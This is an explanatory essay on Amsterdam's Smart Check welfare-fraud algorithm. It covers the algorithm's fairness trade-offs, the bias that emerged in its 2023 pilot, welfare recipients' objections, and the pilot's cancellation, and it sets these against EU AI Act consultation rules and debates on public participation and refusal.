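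The Dutch national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by journalists from three news organisations, describes how Amsterdam tried to do better.

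The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It scored each applicant on 15 facts, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. It did not use gender or nationality, or postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The city's data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city's public Algorithm Register entry for the model, *Researchworthiness*, also lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights.

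The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses figures for the first version to show why this choice mattered.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
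| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated people without Dutch citizenship worse on the first three measures. It treated Dutch citizens worse on the last, because a flag on a Dutch citizen was more often a mistake. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, a model generally can't make all these measures equal at once. Officials chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

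All the figures also depend on investigators' judgements about which applications deserved a closer look, and the city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective. If investigators had been harsher on some groups, a test based on them might not reveal it.

### The welfare recipients' objections

In late 2021, the city presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, an advisory group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, recalls that "everyone was against it". After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued".

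openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform linked to the city, summarises the council's reasons. It considered the use of age discriminatory, and objected that the city would use personal data on algorithms without enough transparency or democratic control. It also thought the intrusion was out of proportion to the problem, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The developers took some of the advice, removing age and other variables that might discriminate, but continued the project. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, thinks the council would never have supported it because "there was too much emotion in that group". But the council's argument about proportion was based on numbers. A more accurate model would not have answered the objection that the city should not search everyone's records for a few cases of fraud.

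Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to address other problems, such as benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living and the need to document every change in a recipient's circumstances. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, later asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied. The city asked recipients about a solution it had already chosen, so these ideas had little chance of influencing the project.

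### The pilot and the decision to stop

The first tests, in 2022, used recent applications, and investigators checked the results without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The developers nearly closed this gap by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigating and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants.

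In mid-2023, the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned, but against different groups.

| Who did the first check | Gender more often wrongly flagged | Nationality more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| First model | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by 30% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Men | Little difference |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

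The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, without being noticeably better at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for flagging too low. More than half the cases in the training data had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but that might not have removed the new bias, which nobody has fully explained.

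openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and the test for bias was inconclusive. The journalists' version is more convincing on performance because they explain their measures and published their data, though the city ran their tests and could not exactly reproduce some of its own results. Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers checked the same applications during the pilot, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

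The two accounts of bias may be easier to reconcile. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but chance could explain the gap of 2.2 percentage points, since the margin of error is about 3 points. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of men, the same 22% relative difference would be hard to explain by chance.

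Intersecting groups would have been even harder to check. De Zwart had warned before the pilot that correcting for nationality might leave the model unfair to migrant women, and that correcting for that might leave it unfair to migrant women in certain areas. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for gender, age, nationality and parenthood only one at a time, so we can't tell from its figures whether this happened. If the 1,600 applicants had been split evenly by gender, Western nationality and parenthood, each of the eight groups would have had 200 people, and the margin of error for a group with 10% wrongly flagged would have been about 4 percentage points.

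De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project, because it risked automating unequal treatment and had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. City councillors supported the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

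### What did consultation without a veto achieve?

The Participation Council's advice changed which facts the model used, but did not stop the city from testing it. The website openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation "crucial" and links the final decision to the council's concerns. The council may have made politicians more cautious, but the project ended because it failed the officials' condition that the model should not discriminate. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have continued against the council's advice.

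A veto would have saved money and spared applicants the pilot. It would also have ended the project before the developers compared the model with the caseworkers and found that the caseworkers were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, points out that the city chose to return to a biased process when it stopped the project. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Van der Vliet says recipients had always known that the old system discriminated. They therefore needed some power over the caseworkers' procedure as well as the model.

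Officials can't safely guess what recipients would say. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI to help make welfare decisions, even when researchers rewarded accurate guesses. A representative survey of residents would therefore have been a poor substitute for the Participation Council. The same research found that a hypothetical right to appeal raised trust only slightly.

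The case also shows how a public agency can differ from a company. Amsterdam described the model in a public register, gave journalists the code, and ran their tests for them on data that privacy law barred the city from sharing. Groot Wassink had to defend the project to elected politicians, and said he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a model with enormous bias. A company selling such a model could have kept the results secret, and would have lost sales by stopping.

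But public agencies are not always so open. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Even in Amsterdam, city councillors learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for a vote. Welfare applicants also depend on the agency more than most customers depend on a company, because they can't apply elsewhere.

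### Do any laws require consultation?

The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must also notify a regulator.

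Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not require organisations to consult anyone. A non-binding explanatory passage in the Act says that they could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed requiring all but small organisations to involve such representatives as far as possible and to give outside bodies six weeks to respond, but the final law left this out. Another article requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, which Arnstein would have placed among the degrees of tokenism.

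The duty to assess these effects does not yet apply. In July 2026 the EU published the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed many of the Act's requirements. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions about welfare, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. ECNL, which campaigns for civil society organisations, warns in *AI Omnibus* that companies may rush non-compliant systems to market before then, and complains that the EU made these changes without a proper public consultation.

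The assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, is more concerned that organisations may now refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating the work, and so consider only risks to privacy. The concern is reasonable, because an accurate and secure database can still help an agency treat people unfairly. But the General Data Protection Regulation tells organisations to seek the views of the people whose data they use, or their representatives, "where appropriate". This makes the older law slightly stronger on consultation than the new one, though an organisation can usually argue that consultation was not appropriate.

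The Omnibus may make intersectional analysis easier because it widens the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. This could help companies that avoid collecting data on race. EDRi counts the change among those that weaken or complicate people's protection. The change could have both effects, since others could misuse the data that auditors need.

Amsterdam's experience suggests what Article 27 might achieve. The city had already assessed the risks to human rights, described the affected groups and planned for human oversight, and it still went ahead with the pilot. Before the pilot, the city wrote in its register that the model treated almost all groups more equally than the existing process did. Critics can challenge an assessment, but the organisation that wants to use the system writes it. The landlords in the repair example would probably not have to write one,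 because ranking repairs is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The United States has gone further in its written rules for federal agencies. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to consult affected communities about AI that could affect people's rights, and not to use it if they concluded it would do more harm than good. The Trump administration replaced these instructions in April 2025. It still tells agencies to seek feedback from users and the public, but it dropped the earlier emphasis on underserved communities. Under both versions, the agency decides what to do with the feedback.

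### Is limited participation better than none?

Supporters of gradual change argue that a small say is better than no say. The industry researcher who defended two-hour sessions took this view, and staff who use the GovAI Coalition's arguments would presumably agree. They can point to Amsterdam, which removed age from its model after recipients objected, and to Anthropic, which added a principle about disability rights to its product after consulting the public. Both changes could affect how a system treats people, although participants did not gain control.

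Critics think that limited participation lends legitimacy to decisions without changing who makes them. The worst form of this is participation-washing, but it can also happen when everyone means well. De Koning found Amsterdam's many assessments and consultations encouraging, although the group that spoke for welfare recipients had asked the city to stop the project. The website openresearch.amsterdam now presents the project as an example of useful participation. Google's roundtable could have a similar effect if the company cited it to defend a product that its members had criticised, though there is no evidence that Google has done so.

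Both arguments could be correct about the same project. The existing studies mostly describe single projects, so they can show that each effect happens but not which is more common.

A group of feminist scholars including Marika Cifor and Patricia Garcia defends a different response, refusal, in the *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (2019). Each declaration in it pairs a refusal with a commitment. For example, the scholars refuse to let others use data about people forever, and commit to retiring data that no longer serve the people they describe. People who refuse in this sense can still accept technology on other terms, as the feminicide activists did when they rejected full automation but accepted a search tool.

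Refusal can also stop a system completely. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examines 40 cases in which organisations gave up an algorithm because of the harm it did or might do. The campaigns went through similar phases. People discovered a problem, worked out its cause, publicised it and put their case to the organisation, which then decided to end the system. People can do most of this work without being invited by the organisation.

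Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents. Feedback from people such as users, campaigners and outside experts contributed to about half of the decisions to abandon them. This feedback was often public backlash, criticism from advocacy groups or investigative journalism. The finding supports the view that outside pressure can change decisions when invited advice often doesn't.

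But the same evidence shows that refusal tends to succeed late. Organisations had already put 77 of the 91 systems into use, so many people may have suffered harm before the systems were abandoned. Fewer than 5% of the database's 2,109 entries involved an abandoned system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* covers only cases where the organisation gave in, so it can't show how many campaigns fail.

Chappidi and Singh also asked practitioners about projects that their organisations had dropped or, in their view, should have dropped. Of the 17 cases, 14 involved development problems, such as poor data or weak performance, and only 3 involved ethical concerns. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a community's objection is more likely to succeed when the system also works badly. Smart Check fits this pattern, because Groot Wassink stopped it after it had failed to outperform the caseworkers and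 had raised doubts about discrimination.

Refusing to take part has a drawback too. The Participation Council stopped working with the Smart Check team after about six months, which kept it from appearing to endorse the pilot. But it then had no part in later decisions, such as how to correct the model or what results would justify continuing.

A group in this position could instead agree to take part only if the organisation wrote down in advance what would end the project. Smart Check's developers knew that the city would cancel it if they could not correct the bias, but officials rather than recipients had set that condition. Recipients might have added that the model must flag fewer people than caseworkers did. The pilot failed that test too, and it would have been easier to apply than the bias test because it only required counting the people flagged.
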